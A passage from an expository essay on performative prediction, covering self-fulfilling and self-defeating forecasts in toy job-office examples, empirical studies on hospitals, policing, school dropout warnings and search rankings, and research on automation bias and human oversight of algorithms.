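| 3 | 37.5 → 38.8 | 37.5 → 41.3 | 40 → 40 |
| 4 | 38.8 → 39.4 | 41.3 → 39.4 | 40 → 40 |
| Eventually | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 |

After a few years, nobody could tell the towns apart by checking forecasts against results. A forecast can be equally accurate whether it encourages people, makes them complacent or has no effect on them. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the future was fixed. In the first town, the office could have brought about any rate from 20 to 70 percent by announcing a different forecast.

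The early years do differ, but in a real town a factory might have opened or closed in the same period, which could also explain the difference. The office could learn more by giving different forecasts to similar people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that it would at least have to save the forecasts it gave and the results. Even that may not be enough if each forecast follows smoothly from a person's records, because the effect of the forecast is then hard to separate from the effect of what is in those records. Random variation in the forecasts makes it possible to separate them.

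A published forecast can still come true after people react to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible, at least with economic theory and statistics alone. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 with an argument that can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the result it leads to, both running from 0 to 100 percent. If small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the result, the curve has no gaps, so it must somewhere meet the diagonal line where forecast and result are equal. A forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has read it.

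In the towns, the line meets the diagonal once, so the office ends up at 40 percent wherever it starts. With a stronger reaction, the line may meet the diagonal at several points. Merton's bank has at least two such points, because whether it survives or fails depends on which outcome depositors expect, and a rumour can change what they expect.

### Stable models and optimal models

Developers of predictive models usually assume that their data come from a fixed distribution, D, which the model can't affect. They look for the settings θ that minimize the average error on such data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use, and write it as D(θ). In the example, θ is a single announced number. In a real system, θ may be thousands of weights, and D(θ) may describe changes in people's records as well as in what happens to them.

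Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the error of model θ on a case Z. Its performative risk is its average error on the data that follow from using it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Developers can check for stability with data from the current model alone, but to check for optimality they would have to know how people would have responded to each alternative.

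Forty percent is the stable forecast in the first town. Suppose the office measures its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a share p find work, the average error is

p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = p − 2pθ + θ²

With p = 0.2 + 0.5θ, the error is 0.20 + 0.1θ. It is 0.24 at the stable forecast of 40 percent, and it reaches its minimum of 0.20 when θ is zero. So a forecaster who minimizes error tells everyone that they have no chance of finding work, and the job-finding rate falls to 20 percent.

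That forecast is badly calibrated, since 20 percent of people do find work. Its error is still smaller than the stable forecast's because people's outcomes have become more alike and so easier to predict. The forecast is "optimal" only in that it minimizes the forecaster's error, and half the people who would have found work under the stable forecast are now unemployed.

Minimising error does much less harm in the self-defeating town. The error there is smallest at a forecast of 42.5 percent, and 38.75 percent of people then find work instead of 40. So whether minimising error pushes people towards a bad outcome depends on how they respond to the forecast.

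Neither definition requires knowing why people respond. The formula 0.2 + 0.5θ could equally describe job seekers who lose heart after a bad forecast or an office that responds to the forecast by offering them fewer courses. The mathematics can help work out how much a prediction affects an outcome, but not who has lost control over that outcome.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. Their condition, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state it, is

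ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

In the towns where people react, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round at least halves the distance to the stable forecast, as in the table. If the share who found work were 1 − θ, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. An office that first forecast 30 percent would forecast 70 the next year, then 30 again, and so on, even though a forecast of 50 would be stable.

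Real offices often react more abruptly than this, because they use cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example in which no single stable model exists. Suppose an office gives a course to everyone whose forecast chance of finding work is 50 percent or less. Everyone who takes the course finds work, and nobody else does. If the office forecasts zero percent for everyone, they all take the course and find work. The refitted model then predicts 100 percent, so nobody gets the course and nobody finds work. The next forecast is zero, and the cycle repeats.

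Farina and Perdomo also cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that when people react too strongly to meet the older condition, finding a single stable model can be too hard for any known efficient method. Farina and Perdomo instead choose at random among several models. They show that developers can make this random choice stable however people respond, provided they train the models with a "no-regret" method, one whose average error ends up almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, a common training method, is a no-regret method under suitable conditions.

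In the office with the 50 percent cutoff, gradient descent would raise the forecast whenever everyone found work and lower it whenever nobody did, so the forecasts would hover around 50 percent. The office would then pick one of these forecasts at random for each person, giving some people slightly more than 50 percent and others slightly less. No single forecast would have done much better on the resulting data, so the mixture is close to stable and the developers no longer have a runaway feedback loop. But chance now decides which job seekers fall just below the cutoff and get a course and a job, and which fall just above it and get neither.

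### Learning, steering and power

A forecaster who can affect people has two ways to reduce error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, they split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = [error of θ on data from D(φ)] + [error of θ on data from D(θ) − error of θ on data from D(φ)]

The first part is the error θ would have if people kept behaving as they do now, and learning means reducing it. The second part is the change in error once people respond to θ, and steering means making that change negative.

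When the office in the self-fulfilling town switches its forecast from 40 percent to zero, it predicts current behaviour less accurately. If 40 percent still found work, its error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But people lose heart, and the error falls to 0.20 entirely because the forecast has changed what they do.

This is a more exact version of Zuboff's claim that the surest way to predict what someone will do is to get her to do it. But an office that only refits its model to last year's results will reach a forecast of 40 percent and stay there, because it can't tell from its data that a forecast of zero would have a smaller error. To find that out, it would have to know how people respond to forecasts or try other forecasts on them. A firm that tests several versions of its service on its users can make such discoveries, and it could start steering people without anyone there having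 planned to.

Performative power measures how far a firm or an office could move people if it tried. For every action open to it, one works out how much each person's data would change on average, and takes the largest result:

P = max over actions f of the average of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)] over all people u

Here z(u) is what happens to person u now and z_f(u) is what would happen under action f. Suppose the first town's office now announces 40 percent and could announce anything from zero to 100. Announcing zero would lower the job-finding rate by 20 percentage points, and announcing 100 would raise it by 30. If a higher forecast never keeps anyone from finding a job, the office's performative power over employment is 0.30. The third town's office has a performative power of zero, so it can reduce its error only by learning.

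Investigators can estimate this power without knowing how people make up their minds. If they measure the effect of one change to a ranking or a forecast, they know that the firm's power is at least that large. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that regulators could use such measurements where the usual tests of market power are hard to apply, for example because a service is free.

Competition can reduce performative power. Morgenstern saw that a single authoritative forecast would affect the economy more than several competing ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple model of firms and users in which a monopoly has the most power, a firm has less when people have alternatives, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A firm also has more power if it can make different predictions for different people. The result for two firms is unlikely to hold fully in practice, because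 the model assumes that people respond rationally and know exactly how the predictor works.

Competition helps only if the people a prediction affects can switch providers. Users of a traffic app can try another one, but an unemployed person can't choose a different public employment office. A tenant would gain little from competition among companies that score tenants, because the companies would compete for landlords' business and each landlord would still choose which score to use.

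### Using the effect to help people

The hospital predicts readmissions in order to prevent them, so its model works as intended when the predictions fail. Fybish and Susnjak report a debate over what modellers should do about such effects. Some think modellers should welcome performativity when it leads to good outcomes, while others think they should predict how people will react and correct for it, so that the forecast stays accurate. Khosrowi, who drew this distinction, finds neither view satisfactory. People may stop finding models credible if the predictions are chosen for their good effects, but modellers who only try to cancel the effects of predictions may give up real benefits.

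In the self-fulfilling town, 40 percent is the only forecast the office can announce that would prove correct. If it announced instead that everyone would find work, 70 percent would, which is far better for the residents. But that announcement would be false, and people who had believed it and stayed unemployed would have good reason to ignore the next one.

The office could instead change the conditions under which people respond, as deposit insurance did for banks. Suppose it pays for courses that raise everyone's chance of finding work by ten percentage points, so the share who find work becomes 0.3 + 0.5θ. The stable forecast is now 60 percent. The courses add ten points directly, and the better forecasts that follow add another ten, without the office misleading anyone. In the self-defeating town, the same courses would raise the rate only from 40 to about 47 percent, because people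 there relax when their prospects improve.

The effect is just as strong in the other direction. If a factory closes and directly lowers everyone's chance of finding work by ten points, 20 percent of job seekers in the town with the self-fulfilling forecast find work instead of 40 percent, and the forecast is again perfectly accurate.

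## Evidence on whether predictions about people alter what they do

In the three invented towns, a formula set how strongly job seekers reacted to a forecast. Researchers have to measure how real people react, and they have done so in online experiments, in schools and on search engines. But some of the best-known results about hospitals and the police come from mathematical models, which can show that an effect is possible but not that it is common.

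### Leaving a dollar behind

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the most direct test, a set of four online experiments with 1,305 people. The experiments examined whether people choose differently when they think an AI has already predicted their choice. Naito and Shirado preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting data.

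The task comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made well known in 1969. A participant faces two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only Box B. Box A holds one dollar. She learns that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B holds three dollars if the AI predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know what it predicted, and her choice can't change what is in the box.

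| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays exactly a dollar more. Someone who takes only Box B therefore gives up a sure dollar.

One argument for taking only Box B treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is good at predicting people, those who take only Box B will mostly find three dollars in it, and those who take both will mostly get one. If the AI is right with probability p, people who take only Box B get 3p dollars on average, and people who take both get 1 + 3(1 − p). The first amount is larger if p is above two thirds. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a good reason to take only Box B.

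Naito and Shirado did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. No AI actually made a prediction, because the researchers had set the answer beforehand. In the first study, 200 people saw either a robot whose eyes followed their cursor or a spinning wheel that would randomly decide what was in Box B. Of those who saw the robot, 41 percent took only Box B, compared with 26 percent of those who saw the wheel (p = 0.025).

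The second study, with 601 people, took place about ten months later. This time, 15.3 percent gave up the dollar when a random generator decided, and 45 percent did when an AI decided. Another group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and to finish by claiming that it knew what they would do. In that group, 42 percent gave up the dollar, so the conversation had no detectable effect beyond that of calling the predictor an AI.

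Across the two studies, the odds of giving up the dollar (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the ratio was about 2 in the first study and above 4 in the second, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. The groups with a random device behaved differently in the two studies, while the groups with an AI behaved much the same.

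Naito and Shirado also conclude that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is too high because between 15 and 26 percent gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box. The share whose choice the AI changed is closer to the difference between the groups, which was 15 to 30 percentage points.

### What the participants were thinking

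Before they learned the result, participants in the second study estimated, on average, that the AI would correctly predict their choice about 62 times in 100. At that rate, taking only Box B would pay $1.86 on average and taking both would pay $2.14, so even someone who accepted the argument from evidence should have taken both. People who took only Box B didn't rate the AI as clearly more accurate than people who took both did.

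Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore can't explain the result by itself. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how much they expect to stick to the choice they had anticipated making. Someone who feels bound to her anticipated choice, and thinks the AI has foreseen it, will see her choice and the contents of the box as linked. A statistical model that combined this reasoning with the ordinary kind fitted the choices much better than one in which everybody ignored the prediction. But each participant chose only once, so the researchers had to infer how bound people felt from the same choices that feeling was supposed to explain.

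Some participants' comments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that they were trying to defy the prediction and had misunderstood the rules, despite passing a test on them. One thought the AI would predict the safe choice, with its guaranteed dollar, and so did the opposite. But if the AI had predicted the safe choice, Box B would have been empty and this person would have got nothing. Defying a prediction, as Véliz recommends, can leave people as badly off as conforming to it.

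These results give little support to Nowotny's appeal to wisdom. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about their knowledge and use of AI were more likely to leave the dollar, while beliefs about free will made no difference. The analyses were exploratory and participants rated themselves, so the finding is only a reason to doubt that familiarity with AI protects people.

The third study replaced the boxes with imagined situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction about whether she would interview elsewhere. A second company then invites her to an interview. Turning it down can't affect the first company's decision, but some participants turned it down anyway. Across three such situations, 10.6 percent made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B when nobody had predicted their behaviour, compared with 26.7 percent when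 an AI had and 36.6 percent when human experts had.

So the effect doesn't depend on AI, and people gave human experts slightly more weight than AI. Nowotny could reply that few people ever had a human expert forecasting their daily choices, but software can do this for everyone. Her argument would then depend on how often people meet predictions about themselves, which these experiments did not vary.

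### Five rounds with the same prediction

In the fourth study, 201 people played the two-box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for about half of them and "both boxes" for the others. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the AI never changed its predictions.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Accuracy rose because people changed their choices, not because the AI improved, though the accuracy figures alone don't show this. Almost all of the increase came from the group for which the AI always predicted "both boxes". People in that group who took only Box B found it empty, and some of them switched to taking both, which earned them a dollar instead of nothing. They made the prediction come true by learning how the AI behaved and using this to their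 advantage, which gave them more control over the outcome.

In the last round, 30.6 percent of this group still took only Box B, twice the share in the second study's groups with a random generator. Naito and Shirado take this to mean that the effect survives repeated failures by the AI. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants had seen only four results before their fifth choice, and the AI had been wrong every time only for those who always took Box B alone. The comparison groups had also chosen just once, so nobody knows how many of them would still take only Box B after five rounds with a random generator.

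All four studies also involved small sums or none. Participants got $3 for taking part and could win at most $4 more. Someone who gives up a dollar out of curiosity might not give up a month's wages. In the first three studies, participants didn't know what the AI had predicted when they chose. The experiments tested whether people act differently when they know that a prediction exists. Nowotny's student, who reads that she will probably fail and stops working, is reacting to the content of the prediction.

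### A better score and more deaths

A prediction can also change what happens to people who know nothing about it, if an institution acts on it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a hospital's use of a model could harm patients even though the hospital would see no decline in the model's performance.

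Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital gives it only to those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour (the figures are invented).

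| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 500 |
| Hospital follows the model | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 |

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that the model gives a better score to a randomly chosen patient who survived than to one who died, with ties counting as half. In the example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 once the hospital follows the model, which counts as an improvement even though 100 more people die.

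The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 percent chance of survival, but only 20 percent now survive, so a calibration check would detect the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have affected any outcomes. Either the hospital treated people as it had before, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. But if the staff refit the model to the new records, it will predict 20 percent, and a calibration check will no longer detect the change.

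Hospitals can also make the opposite mistake and drop a model that is saving lives. As with the readmission warnings, if doctors prevent the heart attacks that a model predicts, its AUC falls.

These results come from proofs and a simulation, without any patient data. The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In the simulation, some models were harmful even though their AUC had gone up, and this happened with treatment effects of ordinary size. The example resembles real practice in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. van Amsterdam and colleagues have shown that an accurate model can cause this kind of harm unnoticed, but they have not shown how many patients have been harmed.

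### Police who find crime where they look

Predictive policing software estimates where crimes are likely to happen so that police can patrol there. In 2018 the computer scientist Danielle Ensign and colleagues published a mathematical model of how such software could skew its own predictions. Officers record the crimes they come across, and they come across few in districts they rarely visit. If the software learns from those records, it sends more patrols to wherever earlier patrols went.

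In a simplified version with invented numbers, officers find six crimes for every ten patrols in the north of a city and five for every ten in the south. They divide their patrols equally in the first year, then each year in proportion to the crimes they found the year before. In the second year, 55 percent of patrols go north, which matches the north's share of crime. But the extra patrols find extra crimes, so the north's share of patrols keeps growing. It reaches 71 percent after five adjustments and 86 percent after ten, although the north still has only 55 percent of the crime.

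This loop changes the records but not necessarily how many crimes people commit. Ensign and colleagues found that the police could prevent it by giving less weight to crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas. The loop is weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, than for drug offences, which the police mostly discover.

The field evidence is more mixed than the model. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported in 2018 on a randomised trial in Los Angeles that gave officers patrol maps from either an algorithm or human analysts. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found a company that sold such software. The trial compared the algorithm with human predictions rather than with no predictions, and it did not follow the software through years of retraining, when Ensign's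 effect would build up.

In 2013, Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated most at risk of being involved in gun violence. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation compared them with similar Chicagoans who were not on the list. The people on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers thought some officers might have used the list to look for suspects. If so, the list increased arrests by changing what the police did, regardless of how the people on it behaved.

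### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The largest body of field evidence comes from schools. From 2012, Wisconsin used a model to predict which middle-school pupils would finish high school on time, based on more than 40 facts about each pupil. The model sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk, and staff could look up the results online. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of these predictions.

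The model was good at ranking pupils. Almost 97 percent of those it rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk. As in the hospital, these figures don't show whether anyone benefited. The state wanted its high-risk predictions to prove wrong, because schools were supposed to respond to a warning by helping the pupil.

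To find out whether that happened, Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoff between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels. The model estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. Pupils got the high-risk label if the top of that range was below 78.5 percent. A pupil whose range ended at 78.4 percent was therefore labeled high risk, and one whose range ended at 78.6 percent was labeled moderate risk. Pupils just either side of the cutoff are practically alike, so if their graduation rates differ, the label is the likely reason.

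Pupils just on the high-risk side of the cutoff were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just on the other side. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, based on 1,888 pupils, so the study doesn't establish whether the label had any effect. If the estimate is right, the effect was about as large as the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The estimated effect of being labeled moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points, which is even less certain.

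If the high-risk label had led many teachers to give up on pupils, or many pupils to give up on themselves, as Nowotny's argument would suggest, graduation rates should have been clearly lower on that side of the cutoff. The lower end of the interval makes a drop of much more than two points hard to reconcile with the data. This result applies only to pupils near the cutoff in districts that used the system. It is also a weak test of what the label does to pupils who believe it, since many pupils may never have known about the label. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin recall that many fellow students were surprised to learn that the state was making such predictions.

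The two students call the label unmotivating and object that white students get it less often. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among pupils with the same actual graduation rate of 80 percent, the model gave white pupils about a 35 percent chance of graduating and other pupils about 60 percent. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white pupils first. This disparity is more serious than the one the students object to if the label mainly brings help, but less serious if it mainly discourages people. The estimate of the label's effect leans towards help, but it is too imprecise to settle the question.

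Accurate predictions may have changed so little partly because they came with no remedy. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores. It did recommend looking at high-risk pupils first, but a counsellor who already knows that a pupil is struggling gains little from a score that confirms it.

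Scores for individual pupils may not have been necessary. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have worked at least as well. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was also "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The researchers warn that their finding might not hold in places less segregated than Wisconsin, or with a very different population, such as New York City.

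Trials elsewhere have found small benefits. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, slightly fewer students were often absent in the schools that had such a system. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also reduced failed courses. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials ended too soon to measure graduation.

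### Moving the first search result

A search engine ranks pages partly by predicting which ones a user will want. People then click more on the top results, so the ranking can help make its own predictions come true. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment to measure how much ranking affects clicks, using a measure called performative power that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had helped develop.

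More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results without the search engines' involvement. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 ordinary searches. Google's first result got 42 percent fewer clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than 50 percent fewer when it moved it down two. When advertisements or shopping boxes were added as well, the drop was 66 percent. The effect on Bing was larger, but less certain because participants rarely used it.

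The experiment is good evidence that a ranking affects behaviour, because its design rules out the explanation that the top result is popular only because it is best. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had a legal dispute in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service, partly because of how Google placed rival services in its results. Google disputed the Commission's analysis of the effect of this placement, and an experiment like this could provide the measurement that the dispute lacked.

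The click data are weaker evidence of lost agency, because the extension recorded where people clicked but not whether they found what they were looking for. A user who clicks on the first result may be relying sensibly on an engine that is usually right, and she can scroll down if it isn't. Businesses further down the page, however, lose customers because of an order they did not choose and can't overrule.

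### Belief, institutional action and retraining

These studies differ in who reacts to the prediction, what the reaction does and how good the evidence is.

| Case | Who reacts | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box game | The person predicted | Self-fulfilling when people learned that it paid to conform | Randomised experiments with invented predictions |
| Search results | The person searching | Self-fulfilling | Randomised field experiment |
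| Radiotherapy | The hospital | Self-fulfilling | Proof and simulation |
| Patrol maps | The police, then the retrained model | Self-fulfilling in the records | Mathematical model; the Los Angeles trial did not test retraining |
| Chicago list | The police | More arrests, no clear change in who was shot | Comparison with similar people |
| Dropout warnings | The school | Self-defeating or no effect | Comparison of pupils near a cutoff |

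The evidence is strongest that people react to predictions they know about, because researchers could assign those predictions at random. This evidence includes the Indian farmers who planted more or less after a monsoon forecast and were mostly better off for it. Whether people lose any control by changing what they do depends on whether the change serves their own aims. It did for the farmers and the players who learned to take both boxes, but not for the players who left a dollar behind.

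When institutions use predictions about people, the models give more cause for alarm than the field data. The Wisconsin predictions seem, if anything, to have helped the pupils. The Chicago list probably harmed some of the people on it by making them more likely to be arrested, not by making shootings more likely. Austria's system for scoring job seekers might have provided a clearer test, but it never came into full use. Two field studies can't rule out that harmful self-fulfilling predictions are common elsewhere, and a hospital like the one in the radiotherapy example would have no reason to suspect a problem.

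Evidence about retraining is the most limited. None of these studies followed a real model through several versions to see whether it was learning from its own effects. Fybish and Susnjak point out that such effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time, and that records also change for unrelated reasons, such as an ageing population. The best indirect evidence comes from search engines. Engineers have long tried to correct click records for the advantage results get from being at the top, which they would not need to do if the records simply reflected what people wanted.

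Even when people believe a prediction, their response can make it either false or true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a service that predicts light traffic on a road. The forecast attracts drivers, who fill the road. The same drivers make a video service's prediction come true when they watch what it recommends.

The evidence is strongest when little is at stake, because researchers can easily randomise a dollar or the order of search results. They could also run more randomised trials in hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some doctors, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The plans of American and European medical regulators concentrate instead on whether a model still predicts well. Better evidence would also require institutions to record what they do with the scores. Wisconsin produced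 its predictions until 2023, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded.

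## Whether people who supervise an algorithm can still overrule it

Most of the scores described so far reached a person before anyone acted on them. A doctor saw the survival estimate, a teacher could look up the dropout warning, and an Austrian adviser would have been free to put a job seeker in a different group. If these people can weigh a prediction and reject it, they can rely on it without losing control over the decision. The economists' proof that free information can't hurt also assumes that people can reject a prediction.

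A person who supervises an algorithm needs more than a rule that lets her overrule it. She also has to notice when the algorithm is wrong and be able to reject its advice without serious consequences for herself.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on it in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed it to attention, because people who receive automated advice tend to skip their own checks, especially when they have a lot else to think about.

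*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the ship's navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See trace both mistakes to trust that doesn't match what the system can do. Trust should also be specific, so that a radiologist might trust a program to find large tumours but not small ones. People who are inclined to trust automation can still catch its failures. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers noticed 19 percent.

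It is hard to know how much to trust a system because people learn when to distrust it by seeing it fail, and good systems seldom fail. Suppose a program is wrong in 2 percent of cases. A doctor who carefully checks 50 of its answers has a 36 percent chance of finding no mistakes, in which case the program will look perfect. If she then checks less often, she will miss more of the mistakes that could have corrected her impression. Lee and See describe the same loop: people monitor automation less once they trust it, so their trust may keep growing even though the automation sometimes fails.

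Feedback can also come too late or not at all. An Austrian adviser would have had to wait up to two years to learn whether a long-term forecast was right. A bail judge waits months to learn whether a defendant she released will return to court, and she never learns what a defendant she detained would have done.

### Does a supervisor improve on the algorithm?

Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share a of cases. Its supervisor corrects a share c of its mistakes, but she also wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. Together they are right in a share

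a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

of cases. This is better than the algorithm alone only if (1 − a)c is larger than aw. If the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time, she has to correct its mistakes at more than four times the rate at which she spoils its correct answers. If it is right 98 percent of the time, she has to do so at more than 49 times that rate. A supervisor who improved on an early version of a program may therefore make a later version worse without having become any less careful.

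*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

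The average combines opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two experiments from a set that used the same design for different tasks illustrate this.

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
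|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall loss in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the 2024 review. There had been some reason to expect the loss to disappear, because the 2024 review found no clear loss or gain when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. In the generative AI experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers). In the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with an AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or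 the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the agents' work may have affected the figures.

The results also vary a great deal. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's suggestions did about 10 percent better than people alone or the model alone. Comparing the two together with whichever does better alone is also a strict test, because an office may not know in advance which one that is.

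People who keep the final say usually gain from the advice, as the economists would expect. But where the AI is better at the task, giving people the final say tends to produce worse outcomes than letting the AI decide alone. A hospital or court that cares only about accuracy then has a reason to take the decision away from them, and that reason gets stronger as models improve.

### When the advice is wrong

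Averages don't show what people do in the cases where overruling matters most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment in the review, recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and did a worse job than recruiters whose AI the researcher had deliberately made worse.

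Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The key question was whether the figure was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to this question to agree with the AI only 67 times. But 38 of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while 29 corrected a mistake. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, though it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

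A low overall rate of harm can also be misleading when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6 percent of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so this harm occurred in one in ten of the cases where it was possible. The overall rate is low mainly because the model was good, so it is little evidence of whether the pathologists could have protected patients from a worse one.

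### Explanations, sources and thinking first

Showing people the reasons for an AI's advice, which might help them tell when it is wrong, has had disappointing results. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 update, people improved more on their own performance when the AI's advice came with explanations, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

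*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. It also cites later studies that had better results when people could check something for themselves, such as similar examples, a source, or an inconsistency in the answer.

Checking matters even more with language models, which can present invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour such as accepting a wrong output, from trust. They give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. They also note that an answer may be partly right, and that questions about a career or a relationship often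 have no agreed right answer. In such cases it is hard to say what would count as correctly overruling the system.

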